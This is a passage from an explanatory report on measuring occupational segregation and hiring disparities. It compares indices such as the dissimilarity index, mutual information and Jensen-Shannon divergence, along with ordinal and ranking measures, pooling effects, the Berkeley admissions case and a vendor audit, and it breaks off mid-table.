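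If two employers also have the same proportions of men and women, the Square Root index, JSD, *M*, *H*, the Isolation index and the Gini index all rank them in the same order as their curves. *D* never reverses that order, but it can give both employers the same score. For example, merging sales with engineering raises the curve and lowers the other indices, but *D* doesn't change because the largest gap from the diagonal is still 50 points.

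Lasso de la Vega and Volij (2013), in *Segregation, Informativeness and Lorenz Dominance*, recount that David James and Karl Taeuber stated a version of this result about the curves in 1985 without a proof. Hutchens (1991), in *Segregation curves, Lorenz curves, and inequality in the distribution of people*, then proved it for the special case in which every occupation has the same number of members of one group, such as women. Lasso de la Vega and Volij proved it for any ranking that meets three conditions. The ranking must ignore the names of the jobs. It must stay the same when one group is multiplied in size without changing its job distribution (composition invariance). It must also treat segregation as higher whenever an employer splits a job into parts with different mixes of groups (a strict form of the unit division property).

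The Square Root index and equal-weight JSD meet all these conditions. *D* fails the strict form of unit division because some uneven splits leave it unchanged, so it can tie. *M*, *H* and the Isolation index lack composition invariance, so the guarantee applies to them only when the employers have the same group shares.

### Jobs as signals of a person's group

The proof uses an idea that the statistician David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s for comparing experiments. An experiment produces a signal about an unknown fact. One experiment is at least as informative as another if altering its signal by some random rule can produce the other's signal. The rule must not depend on the unknown fact, so it can lose information but never add any. In segregation, the signal is a person's job and the unknown fact is the person's sex.

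Suppose the invented employer moves one in five of its engineers of each sex into clerk jobs, and one in five of its clerks of each sex into engineering jobs. It now has 25 male and 10 female engineers, and 10 male and 25 female clerks. A person's job now predicts their sex less well. The curve rises to pass through (50, 20) and (80, 50). *D* falls from 0.50 to 0.30, *M* from 0.286 to 0.096, and the Isolation index from 0.357 to 0.129.

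Any random reassignment of this kind has two steps. The employer first splits each job into parts with the same mix of men and women as the whole job, such as the fifth of engineers who will move and the four-fifths who will stay. Splitting changes no index. The employer then merges some of the parts, such as the engineers who stay and the clerks who join them, which cannot raise any index. So if a sex-blind reassignment can turn one employer's job distributions into another's, none of the indices can rank the second employer as more segregated. Lasso de la Vega and Volij proved that, for two groups, such a reassignment exists exactly when the first employer's curve lies nowhere above the second's. With three or more groups there is no single curve, but Blackwell's comparison still applies.

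Without equal group shares, the measures can rank two employers differently even when one employer's curve is lower. Suppose a third employer has 190 men and 10 women, with the invented employer's original job shares of 60/30/10 and 10/30/60. Its curve is lower than that of the employer that reassigned its staff, so *D* is higher, at 0.50 against 0.30. But *M* is lower, at 0.060 against 0.096, and so is the Isolation index, at 0.116 against 0.129, because these two measures also reflect how few women there are.

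### Two firms whose curves cross

When two employers' curves cross, reasonable indices can disagree about which employer is more segregated, even if both have the same group shares. For example, firms X and Y each employ 100 men and 100 women. Firm X has two jobs, one held by 65 men and 35 women and the other by 35 men and 65 women. Firm Y has three jobs, one held by 20 men, one by 20 women, and one by 80 men and 80 women.

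| | Firm X | Firm Y | More segregated |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 0.30 | 0.20 | X |
| Gini | 0.30 | 0.36 | Y |
| Square Root | 0.046 | 0.200 | Y |
| JSD, *M* and *H* | 0.066 | 0.200 | Y |
| Isolation | 0.090 | 0.200 | Y |

Y's curve starts below X's because Y's first job has 20% of the women and no men. It is above X's curve between 43% and 77% of the women, then drops below it again. The largest gap from the diagonal is in this middle section, where X's curve is lower, so *D* is higher for X. The other indices give more weight to the ends of the curve, where the most lopsided jobs are.

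Someone who knows each person's job and guesses the more common sex in that job will be right 65% of the time at firm X and 60% at firm Y. With equal numbers of men and women, this success rate is always (1 + *D*)/2, so *D* in effect measures how often the best guess is right. But the guesser is never certain at firm X, whereas at firm Y the job reveals the sex of 40 people and gives no help with the other 160. *M* is larger for firm Y because certainty about a few people adds more bits than a slight advantage in guessing everyone's sex.

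Which firm is worse depends on the purpose of the measurement. A regulator looking for jobs that exclude one sex would be more worried about firm Y. For estimating how many people would have to change jobs to give men and women the same distribution, firm X has the larger problem, with 30 women compared with 20 at firm Y.

Measures other than *D* can also rank cases differently. Suppose one company has two jobs, one 80% men and the other 80% women, and another company has 32% of its staff in single-sex jobs and the rest in jobs with equal numbers of men and women. The Isolation index is higher for the first company (0.36 against 0.32), but *M* is higher for the second (0.32 against 0.28).

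### How far JSD can depart from D

*D* does limit how large or small JSD can be. With equal weights,

1 − *h*((1 + *D*)/2) ≤ JSD ≤ *D*

where *h* of a single number means the entropy of a two-way split in that proportion.

The upper limit follows from the rule about merging, which also means that splitting jobs cannot lower JSD. Each job can be split into a part with the same share of men as of women and a remainder that contains only one sex. Firm X's first job has 65% of the men and 35% of the women, so it splits into a part with 35% of each and a remainder with 30% of the men. Across all jobs, the single-sex remainders contain a share *D* of each group, and knowing that a person is in one of them removes the whole bit of uncertainty about their sex. Knowing that a person is in a shared part removes none. JSD after the splits is therefore exactly *D*, so before them it was *D* or less.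 Firm Y's jobs are already in this form, so its JSD equals its *D* of 0.20.

For the lower limit, let *s* be the share of the more common sex in a job, with men and women weighted equally. Over all the staff, the average of 1 − *h*(*s*) is JSD and the average of *s* is the guesser's success rate, (1 + *D*)/2. Because 1 − *h*(*s*) rises more and more steeply as *s* moves away from one half, variation in *s* between jobs raises JSD when the average *s* is fixed. If half the staff were in 50/50 jobs and half in 80/20 jobs, the average *s* would be 0.65, as at firm X, but JSD would be 0.139 instead of 0.066. JSD is lowest, at 1 − *h*((1 + *D*)/2), when *s* is the same in every job. Firm X is at this limit because *s* is 0.65 in both jobs.

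Briët and Harremoës (2008) proved both limits in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, as part of a result about a wider family of divergences. They also derived a simpler lower limit of about 0.72*D*² bits, which gives 0.065 for firm X, very close to the true value. JSD can therefore shrink roughly with the square of *D*, which is one reason moderate gaps can look negligible in bits.

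The limits are wide enough that the two measures can often rank a pair of employers in opposite orders. A *D* of 0.30 is compatible with any JSD from 0.066 to 0.30, and a *D* of 0.20 with any from 0.029 to 0.20. But some rankings are certain from *D* alone. The invented employer's *D* of 0.50 means its JSD must be at least 0.189, so any employer with a *D* below 0.189 is less segregated on both measures.

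When there are only two outcomes, such as hired and not hired, the upper limit is lower, because firm Y's pattern needs three outcomes. Briët and Harremoës give the limit as *h*(*D*/2) − *h*(*D*)/2. Here *D* is the difference between the two selection rates, so a difference of 20 percentage points can produce at most 0.108 bits.

### The same impact ratio at different selection rates

Selection rates of 100% and 80% reach that maximum. They also have an impact ratio of exactly 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. The same ratio can arise from much lower rates, and *M* is then far smaller. These figures assume equal numbers of applicants from the two groups:

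| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Rate difference | Odds ratio | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.8% | 0.8 | 0.2 points | 1.25 | 0.00008 bits |
| 10% and 8% | 0.8 | 2 points | 1.28 | 0.0009 bits |
| 50% and 40% | 0.8 | 10 points | 1.50 | 0.0073 bits |
| 100% and 80% | 0.8 | 20 points | infinite | 0.108 bits |

*M* is about 1,300 times as large in the last row as in the first, although in every row 56% of the people selected come from the first group and 44% from the second. Learning that an applicant was selected therefore removes the same 0.009 bits of uncertainty about the applicant's group in each row. The rows differ in how many applicants are selected and in how much a rejection reveals about the applicant's group. When the selection rates are 1% and 0.8%, fewer than one applicant in a hundred is selected, and a rejection reveals almost nothing. When the rates are 100% and 80%,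 everyone rejected comes from the second group. These people are 10% of all applicants, and each rejection removes a full bit of uncertainty, which accounts for 0.100 of the 0.108 bits in *M*.

No threshold for *M* can therefore replace the four-fifths rule. A limit of 0.001 bits would fail an employer with selection rates of 50% and 40% but pass one with rates of 1% and 0.5%, where *M* is about 0.0006 bits even though the second group's chance of selection is half the first group's.

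Tool A selects 60% of one group and 45% of the other, while tool B selects 10% and 7%. *M* is 0.0163 bits for tool A and 0.0021 bits for tool B, so by this measure tool A is worse by a factor of almost eight. The rate difference and the odds ratio also rank tool A as worse, but the impact ratio ranks tool B as worse.

*M* and the rate difference don't always rank cases the same way, however. Suppose one employer selects 50% of men and 45% of women, and another selects 3% of men and no women. The rate difference is larger at the first employer (5 points against 3), but *M* is larger at the second (0.0152 bits against 0.0018). The impact ratio also shows a greater disparity at the second employer, where it is 0, than at the first, where it is 0.9. A given rate difference gives a larger *M* when the rates are close to 0% or 100% than when they are near 50%.

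### Should the relative size of the groups matter?

If women are 10% of the invented employer's hires instead of half, *M* falls from 0.286 to 0.111 bits, while *D* stays at 0.50. *H* falls only from 0.286 to 0.236, because it is *M* divided by the group entropy, which also falls, from 1 bit to 0.469.

Researchers have argued for decades about whether an index should change in such a case. One side holds that segregation is about how each group is distributed across jobs, so the index should stay the same if those distributions do. This property, called composition invariance, has an obvious appeal in hiring. Suppose an employer that used to hire 90 men and 10 women starts to hire 50 of each, and places the same share of each group in each job as before. *M* more than doubles, although a woman the employer hires is as likely as before to become an engineer.

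Supporters of weighting groups by size argue that an organization becomes more segregated when its most segregated groups grow. As an extreme example, suppose a company has 1,000 employees in three ethnic groups. Two groups have 490 members each and identical job distributions, and the third has 20 members who all work in a job that nobody else holds. JSD with equal weights is 0.918 bits, or 58% of its maximum, even though 98% of the staff work in jobs where the two large groups are perfectly mixed. *M* is 0.141 bits. The lower figure seems to describe the company as a whole better, although an auditor concerned with the third group would be right to examine it separately.

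A parallel dispute concerns the sizes of the jobs. If the invented employer hires three times as many salespeople, still half of them women, no job's mix of men and women changes. Some researchers argue that an index should then stay the same, a property known as occupational invariance. *D* does not have it:

| | Original hires | Women 10% of hires, same job shares | Three times the sales hires, same mix in each job |
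|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| *M* | 0.286 | 0.111 | 0.179 |
| *H* | 0.286 | 0.236 | 0.179 |

*M* has neither property. In *The invariance properties of the mutual information index of multigroup segregation*, Mora Villarrubia and Ruiz-Castillo (2009) argue that both properties have strong implications and that an overall index need not satisfy either. They suggest splitting a change in *M* into parts, one of which measures the change in how groups are spread over units separately from the change in group sizes.

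For a table with two groups and two outcomes, the odds ratio has both properties. It stays the same if the number of applicants from one group doubles at the same selection rate, or if the number selected from each group doubles while the number rejected stays the same. This is an advantage when comparing employers with different applicant pools and numbers of openings. Extending it to larger tables is harder. Mora and Ruiz-Castillo (2008), in *Isolating Changes in Net Residential Segregation from the Effect of Demographic Factors*, note that Maria Charles and David Grusky discussed an index with both properties for two groups, but knew of none for more than two.

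The same paper shows that the choice of index can change a study's conclusion. Mora and Ruiz-Castillo compared public-school students in American urban areas in 1989–90 and 2005–06, treating school districts as neighborhoods. *M* rose even though every minority had become less segregated, partly because minorities, the more segregated groups, made up a growing share of students. After they separated out the demographic changes, the remaining segregation had fallen considerably. Two indices that ignore group sizes, including a version of *D* for several groups, also fell, but by less. When they swapped the roles of groups and districts, so that the indices ignored district sizes instead, both rose. Someone who chose an index after seeing these results could have reported either a rise or a fall.

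Dividing by a maximum, as *H* does, is a partial remedy, but it changes what the index measures. *M* can reach 2 bits with four groups of equal size, but only 1.36 if one group has 70% of the people and the others 10% each. del Río and Alonso-Villar (2019), in *On Measuring Segregation in a Multigroup Context*, explain that an undivided index measures how far a workforce is from an even distribution, whereas a divided one measures how close it is to the most segregated distribution its group sizes allow. That extreme differs from case to case. In a workforce of 200, a group that shares no job with anyone else is missing from jobs that employ 80% of the workforce if it has 40 members, but only 60% if it has 80. Both groups would score 1 on an index that divides by the maximum.

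Del Río and Alonso-Villar applied both kinds of index to the occupations of white women in the largest American metropolitan areas, using census survey data from 2012–16. Each kind identified areas that the other did not. An auditor ranking many employers could expect similar disagreement, particularly if women's share of the workforce varies widely between them. This is another reason to use *D* or equal-weight JSD for a ranking that compares only men and women.

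### Studies of agreement between fairness measures

Machine learning researchers have tested whether different fairness measures agree on the same models. Most of these measures require a correct answer for each person, such as whether an applicant was qualified, which the tables of groups and outcomes discussed here don't include. The main exception is the selection-rate difference, which these researchers call the statistical parity difference.

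*Fair Enough* (2021) compared 26 measures for classifiers on seven data sets and found that the measures fell into seven clusters. Measures in the same cluster agreed on every data set about whether a model was fair, but measures from different clusters could disagree. One cluster contained differences and ratios between groups, calculated from counts of correct and incorrect decisions. Another contained measures of whether similar individuals received the same outcome. Agreement within a cluster doesn't guarantee the same ranking, because two measures can both classify a pair of models as unfair and still differ on which is worse.

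*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examined methods for reducing bias in models that use tabular data. It used rank correlations, which are closer to the question of ordering, and found positive correlations between three measures: the selection-rate difference, the same difference among people who merited selection, and an average of the gaps among those who did and those who did not. All three are differences between rates, so it isn't surprising that they tend to correlate, and the result doesn't show that ratios or *M* would correlate with them.

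The base rate, which is the share of people who merit selection, also affects these measures. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024) lists every way to divide 56 people between two groups, two true classes (merited selection or not) and two decisions, about 553 million tables. It then examines how the distributions of six measures change with the base rate. The distribution of the selection-rate difference changed, but its chance of being exactly zero stayed nearly constant, and it was undefined only when a group had no members. When few people merited selection, the selection-rate difference among them was less reliable, because it could take only a handful of values and was more often exactly zero or undefined.

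Brzezinski and colleagues treated every table as equally likely, which is unrealistic, so they also trained six kinds of classifier on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. The selection-rate difference was again among the most stable measures as the share of high earners varied from 1% to 99%. They tested differences rather than ratios, partly because ratios more often involve dividing by zero.

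The most dramatic claim of disagreement, in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026), is also the least convincing. The paper proposes an index of disagreement that is 0 when all measures score and rank the groups identically. The index was between 1.10 and 1.14 for one face-recognition model and between 0.99 and 1.05 for another, which Alsayed interprets as substantial disagreement. The groups were based on the first letter of people's names, not on demographics. More importantly, the measures agree on the order of the four groups in the representative results, because accuracy falls from the first group to the last while both error rates rise. The index calculated from those results is 0.91 if one ranks both accuracy and error rates from low to high, which puts the best group last on accuracy and first on the error rates. It drops to 0.02 if one first converts accuracy into an overall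 error rate.

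## Measuring who gets the better jobs

Mutual information (*M*), Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) and the dissimilarity index (*D*) show how much men's and women's job distributions differ, but not which sex has the better jobs. Suppose the invented employer pays its engineers $100,000, its sales staff $70,000 and its clerks $60,000. The men it hired split 60/30/10 over these jobs and average $87,000. The women split 10/30/60 and average $67,000. Two changes to the example make a large difference to pay and none to the indices:

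| | Men's average | Women's average | *D* | *M* and JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hires | $87,000 | $67,000 | 0.50 | 0.286 |
| Men and women trade places | $67,000 | $87,000 | 0.50 | 0.286 |
| Engineers and clerks both earn $80,000 | $77,000 | $77,000 | 0.50 | 0.286 |

The indices don't take into account which group is ahead or how valuable each job is. Measuring stratification requires both, so the jobs must be ranked or given values.

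Despite its name, the "stratification index" in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures segregation rather than who gets the better jobs. In the study, language models assigned members of four fictional groups to four classes of jobs, one including doctors and another janitors. The index equals *M* if the groups all have the same number of hires and so do the classes. It reaches its maximum of 2 bits when each group has a class to itself, whichever group gets the doctors' class.

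The omission matters in real data. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) compared language models choosing between a man and a woman for Indian job advertisements, at settings where each model chose women half the time. Two models had similar values of *D*, about 0.32 and 0.33, but the first chose women for jobs paying about 16% more than those it chose men for, and the second chose women for jobs paying about 57% less.

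### Average pay and earth mover's distance

The simplest remedy is the difference in average pay, which is positive if men earn more and negative if women do. To isolate placement, the analyst assigns everyone in a job the same standard pay, because a gap based on individual salaries also includes unequal pay for the same job. If the employer paid its female engineers $90,000 instead of $100,000, the gap in individual salaries would grow from $20,000 to $21,000 even though placement had not changed.

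When there are several groups, each can have its own score. del Rio and Alonso-Villar (2014) proposed an index of a group's gains or losses from its occupational segregation. The index is zero if the group is not segregated or if all occupations pay the same, and it rises when members move to better-paid occupations. A simple measure with these properties is the group's average pay minus everyone's average pay, divided by everyone's average pay. For the invented employer, this is −13% for women and +13% for men.

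Averages can hide differences that cancel out. Suppose half of a company's men earn $100,000, the other half earn $60,000, and all its women earn $80,000. The gap in average pay is zero, although no man has the same pay as any woman. Earth mover's distance measures this difference as the smallest amount, averaged over one group's members, that their pay would have to change, up or down, for the group's pay distribution to match the other's. At this company, half of the women would have to move to jobs paying $20,000 more and half to jobs paying $20,000 less, so the distance is $20,000 per woman.

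At the invented employer, half of the women would have to move from clerical work to engineering, a step of $40,000. The distance is 0.5 × $40,000 = $20,000, the same as the pay gap. (If every move between jobs counted as 1, the distance would be *D*.) The two figures match whenever one group is never behind at any pay level. Earth mover's distance is never negative, so it cannot show which group is ahead. It is most useful alongside the pay gap, to check whether the average hides differences between the groups.

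Both measures are harder to use if the table includes rejected applicants. Counting a rejection as $0 gives $21,750 per male applicant and $16,750 per female applicant, a gap of $5,000. But rejected applicants usually find work elsewhere, and their pay there is unknown. Treating "not hired" as the lowest outcome, without giving it a dollar value, is easier to defend, but it requires a measure that uses only the order of the outcomes.

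### Segregation at every cut in the job order

The segregation curve becomes such a measure if the analyst orders the jobs by pay instead of by their share of men. *Segregation of women into low-paying occupations in the United States* calls the result a concentration curve. If the curve never rises above the diagonal, then at every pay level, the share of all women who work in jobs at or below that level is at least as large as the share of all men who do. A concentration index can summarize this curve in one number, as the Gini index does for the segregation curve, but it counts any area above the diagonal as negative.

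This index is 0.65 for the invented employer, the same as the Gini index, because the better-paid jobs are also the more male ones. For a man and a woman picked at random from the hires, the man has the better-paid job 72% of the time and the woman 7% of the time, and the index is the difference. It would be −0.65 if the men and women swapped jobs, and zero if engineers and clerks earned the same. In the paper's data, as gender segregation of American occupations declined, stratification by pay fell further and for longer, so an index of segregation alone would have understated women's progress.

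Reardon, in *Measures of Ordinal Segregation*, took another route, which keeps the link to information theory. Cut the ordered jobs into a lower and a higher part, measure segregation between the two parts, and average the results over every possible cut:

*H*ₒ = Σ *v* *H* / Σ *v*

Here *v* is the entropy of the split between lower and higher jobs at a given cut, and *H* is the mutual information between sex and that split, divided by *v*. (Theil's *H*, as used for the hiring tables, divides by the entropy of the groups instead.)

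The invented employer has two cuts:

1. Below the first cut are the clerks, who make up 10% of the men, 60% of the women and 35% of all hires. The entropy of a 35/65 split is 0.934 bits. Knowing a person's sex reduces it to an average of 0.720 bits, so *M* is 0.214 bits and *H* is 0.214/0.934 = 0.229.
2. Below the second cut are the clerks and sales staff, who make up 40% of the men, 90% of the women and 65% of all hires. The entropies are the same as before, so *H* is again 0.229.

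The average, *H*ₒ, is therefore 0.229.

Reardon illustrates the effect of order with four occupations. From highest to lowest, they have 40 men and 10 women, 30 men and 20 women, 20 men and 30 women, and 10 men and 40 women. If the top two swap staff, and the bottom two do the same, *D* stays at 0.40 and *M* at 0.154 bits, because the four mixes of men and women are unchanged. But *H*ₒ falls from 0.115 to 0.053, because the most lopsided occupations have moved from the ends of the order to the middle.

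Larger moves also change the index more. If one of the invented employer's male engineers swaps jobs with a female clerk, *H*ₒ falls from 0.229 to 0.191. If he swaps with a saleswoman instead, it falls only to 0.210, because the swap crosses one cut instead of two.

Like *M*, *H*ₒ does not show which sex has the better jobs. Reversing the order of the jobs, or exchanging the men and women, leaves it at 0.229. An analyst has to either report which sex is ahead at each cut as well, or use the concentration index.

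The weights are also questionable, because barriers to the top jobs have little effect on the index. Cuts that divide the staff in half get the most weight, since they give the most information about a randomly chosen person. Suppose a company of 500 men and 500 women has 10 executives, all men, a middle rank of 240 men and 250 women, and a bottom rank of 250 men and 250 women. The cut below the executives gets 7% of the weight, and *H*ₒ is only 0.009. Weighting the cuts equally, an option that Reardon mentions, would give 0.062. Reardon's index also lacks one of the main attractions of *M*, since it does not split into segregation between and within families of adjacent jobs.

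*Measures of Income Segregation* (Reardon, 2011) extended the approach to exact incomes, and its measures still don't depend on how unequal incomes are. Likewise, if the invented employer doubled its engineers' pay to $200,000, the pay gap would rise from $20,000 to $70,000 but *H*ₒ would not change. So *H*ₒ is better than the pay gap for comparing places or years with different pay scales, but worse for estimating how much pay women lose.

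### Ranked shortlists

Recruiting software often produces a ranked list of candidates instead of filling jobs. A higher place is better, because recruiters may never reach the candidates further down. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe measures they used for LinkedIn's recruiter search. The simplest is a group's skew at rank *k*:

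Skew at *k* = ln(group's share of the top *k* / group's desired share)

In the paper's example, 32,000 men and 48,000 women are qualified, so the desired shares are 40% and 60%. If the top 100 has 20 men and 80 women, the men's skew is ln(0.20/0.40) = −0.69 and the women's is ln(0.80/0.60) = 0.29. The paper gives −0.3 for the men, which is the base-10 logarithm. A negative skew means the group is underrepresented, so this measure does show direction.

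*Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (2020) points out that zero skew for every group is equivalent to independence at that depth, provided the desired shares are the groups' shares of the candidate pool. Skew can also be converted into a selection-rate ratio. The men's skew minus the women's is −0.98, and e^−0.98 is 0.375, which is the men's rate of reaching the top 100 divided by the women's.

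Skew has a separate value for each group and depth. Taking the lowest value across groups (MinSkew) identifies the worst-represented group, but the analyst must still choose *k*, and skew is minus infinity if the top *k* contains nobody from a group. Normalized discounted cumulative Kullback-Leibler divergence (NDKL) covers the whole list with one number:

NDKL = (1/*Z*) Σ KL(top *i* ‖ desired) / log₂(*i* + 1)

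The sum runs over every depth *i* from 1 to the end of the list. At each depth, KL uses natural logarithms to measure how far the groups' shares of the top *i* are from the desired shares. Weighting each KL value by 1/log₂(*i* + 1) makes the early places count more, and dividing by *Z*, the sum of these weights, turns the total into a weighted average.

KL is never negative, so a surplus of women at one depth adds to a shortage at another instead of offsetting it. Consider three rankings of four men (M) and four women (W), with desired shares of one half:

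| Ranking | Women's places | NDKL |
|---|---|---|
| M W M W M W M W | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.185 |
| M M W W M W M W | 3, 4, 6, 8 | 0.296 |
| M M W W W W M M | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.301 |

The third ranking places two women higher than the second ranking does and none lower, but its NDKL is higher. Women are still missing from the top two places and are now overrepresented in the top six, with four places. A developer who tries to make up for a male-dominated first page by filling the second with women can therefore make the score worse. Scoring this way is reasonable if the ranking should match the target at every depth, but not if the aim is to give women as much overall exposure as men. Geyik and colleagues acknowledge that NDKL cannot distinguish bias against women from equal bias against men. Swapping every M and W in the table would leave all three scores unchanged.

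The first ranking's score needs to be compared with the best attainable value. NDKL is zero if the shares match the target at every depth, but the first place must go to either a man or a woman, which alone adds 0.175 to the score of any list of eight. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, complains that researchers often use fairness measures without knowing which outputs produce the fairest score. The lowest attainable NDKL falls as lists get longer, so comparing the scores of a shortlist of eight and one of 100 is misleading.

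In another test LinkedIn used, a group with a desired share of *p* must have at least *p* × *k* members, rounded down, in the top *k* for every *k*. The first ranking in the table passes, and the other two fail at the second place. In a three-week experiment in 2018, LinkedIn reordered the results for half of its recruiter users so that the gender split matched that of the candidates who met each search's criteria. The share of searches that passed rose from 33% to 95%. Average MinSkew in the top 100 rose from −0.259 to −0.011, which means the worse-represented gender went from about 77% of its desired share to 99%. The number of messages recruiters sent did not change significantly. However, as with the filters in OFCCP's hospital example, the test would miss a criterion that screened out most women, because the desired split is based only on candidates who met the criteria.

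### Who sets the order of jobs

Software supplies the order of a ranked list, but somebody has to decide which jobs are better. Pay is the obvious basis, but it is often missing. Only 36% of the advertisements in *Who Gets the Callback?* gave a salary range. Pay also leaves out hours, security and prospects. An auditor might reasonably rank the invented employer's clerks above its sales staff because the clerks have more regular hours. That change would lower *H*ₒ from 0.229 to 0.118 and the concentration index from 0.65 to 0.35.

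A different ranking can reverse the result. Jarman and colleagues (2012) compared men's and women's occupations in several industrialized countries. They found men ahead when they ranked occupations by pay, but women consistently ahead when they used CAMSIS, a scale of social standing based on who marries and befriends whom. Women's position also tended to be better in countries with more segregation. This fits *The Vertical Dimension of Occupational Segregation* (Blackburn, Brooks and Jarman, 2001), which questioned the view that high segregation means high inequality. But an advantage in social standing doesn't provide income, so it seems wrong to treat it as canceling a disadvantage in pay.

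Pay may partly depend on who does the work. *Revisiting Occupational Segregation and the Valuation of Women's Work* (Liepmann and Hegewisch, 2026) uses US survey data from 1972 to 2024 and finds that occupations with a larger share of women still pay significantly less, with care work a particular concern. This correlation does not prove that employers pay less because women do the work, but if they do, ranking jobs by pay builds that undervaluation into the measure. The ranking would then be a poor guide to how skilled or valuable the work is, although it would still reflect what workers receive.

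Suppose the invented employer raises its clerks' pay from $60,000 to $80,000. The pay gap halves to $10,000, and *H*ₒ falls to 0.118 because clerks now rank above sales staff. *M* is still 0.286 because nobody has changed jobs. An auditor concerned with women's earnings would see an improvement, but one concerned with women's access to engineering would not. Since the choice of order can determine the result, auditors should choose the order before they see the data, and publish the job distributions so that others can try a different order.

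## Pooled data, separate positions and qualifications

After choosing a measure, an auditor must decide which applications to count together. Large employers fill many positions at once, and one software vendor may screen applicants for more than a hundred employers. Pooling all these applications can hide a gap that exists in every position, or create a gap that exists in none.

### How pooling hides and creates gaps

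Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to an employer for driving jobs, and another 100 men and 100 women apply for reception jobs. The employer selects 60% of the men and 20% of the women for driving, but 20% of the men and 60% of the women for reception. For each job, the impact ratio is 0.33 and the mutual information (*M*) between sex and selection is 0.125 bits. In the pooled data, the employer selects 80 of the 200 men and 80 of the 200 women, so the ratio is 1 and *M* is 0.

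Another employer selects men and women at the same rate for every job. It selects 50% of the 160 men and 40 women who apply for technician jobs. Its press office has few openings, and it selects 10% of the 40 men and 160 women who apply there. In total it selects 84 of 200 men and 36 of 200 women, so the pooled impact ratio is 0.43 and *M* is 0.051 bits. This disparity appears only because most of the women applied for the jobs that were harder to get.

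Statisticians call such disappearances and reversals Simpson's paradox. Conditional mutual information avoids both errors by comparing only people who applied for the same position:

*M*(group; selection | position) = Σ (position's share of applications) × *M* within the position

It is zero only if every position selects all groups at the same rate. Gaps in opposite directions can't cancel, because *M* is never negative. The chain rule then splits the total into the sorting of applicants across positions and the selection within them:

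*M*(group; position and selection) = *M*(group; position) + *M*(group; selection | position)

| | Driving and reception | Technicians and press office |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting across positions | 0 | 0.278 bits |
| Selection within positions | 0.125 bits | 0 |
| Total | 0.125 bits | 0.278 bits |
| Pooled *M*, ignoring position | 0 | 0.051 bits |

Pooled *M* can't exceed the total of the two parts, but it doesn't correspond to either one. It can be larger or smaller than the selection part, so an auditor with only pooled data can't work out what happened within positions.

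The split also distinguishes between the two histories of the invented employer. If men and women applied for different jobs and the employer hired a quarter of each sex for every job, the sorting part is 0.286 bits and the selection part is 0. If everyone applied to a common pool and managers chose the jobs, the applicants did no sorting, so there is no such part to separate out. An auditor should therefore find out who sorted people into jobs before attributing the sorting to applicants' choices.

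### The Berkeley admissions study

The best-known real case is from university admissions. In fall 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied for graduate study, a ratio of 0.78. In 1975, Peter Bickel and two colleagues examined the 101 departments separately and found no significant difference between the sexes within departments, as Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues recount in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025). Women had tended to apply to the departments that rejected most applicants.

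The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

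Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments but the lower rate overall. A second page from the University of Pennsylvania recalculates the overall rates as if men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions. The recalculated rates are 39% for men and 43% for women.

Calculated from the table, pooled *M* is 0.015 bits. *M* is 0.19 bits for sorting across departments, and the conditional measure, for selection within departments, is only 0.003 bits. Department A, which favored women, contributes nearly nine-tenths of the conditional measure. An auditor would need the admission rates to see which sex was ahead.

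Reweighted rates like the 39% and 43% show which group is selected more often, but opposite differences in separate positions can cancel out. Bhadane and colleagues point out that the average effect of sex on admission could be zero if one department favored men and another favored women. This happens with the employer with driving and reception jobs, whose reweighted rates are 40% for both sexes. It makes sense to report reweighted rates and conditional *M* together.

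In an exchange with Bickel, the statistician William Kruskal objected that comparing applicants within a department can mislead if something unmeasured affects both where people apply and whether they get in. Suppose 100 men apply to a department and half of them are qualified. Only 50 women apply, all of them qualified, because the department's reputation deters the rest. If the department admits 60% of the qualified men, 30% of the qualified women and nobody else, both sexes have an admission rate of 30%.

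Bhadane and colleagues developed a statistical test that allows for such unmeasured causes, using an inequality from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For each department, the analyst calculates what share of all men applied there and were admitted, does the same for women, and keeps the larger share. The analyst repeats this for men and women who applied there and were rejected, then adds the two larger shares. If the sum exceeds 1 for any department, unmeasured differences between applicants can't explain the pattern, and sex must have affected decisions directly.

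The test detects only extreme cases. The six Berkeley departments pass, with a largest sum of about 0.32. The employer with driving and reception jobs also passes, with a sum of 0.7, even though its impact ratio is 0.33 for each job. A pass therefore means only that the data are compatible with fair decisions.

Even if no department discriminated, people can disagree about whether the overall result was fair. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) notes that the 1975 study blamed women's upbringing and education for steering them towards crowded, poorly funded fields with worse job prospects. On that view, the sorting part of *M* measures an injustice, but changing how admissions committees decide would not correct it.

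### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling hid gaps in data on about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The applications date from December 2018 to December 2022, and pymetrics screened all of them. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, it recommended 58% of applicants.

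The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact on a racial group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. The table gives their results for four groups, with pooled ratios calculated from the pooled rates:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | Share of group's applications that went to them |
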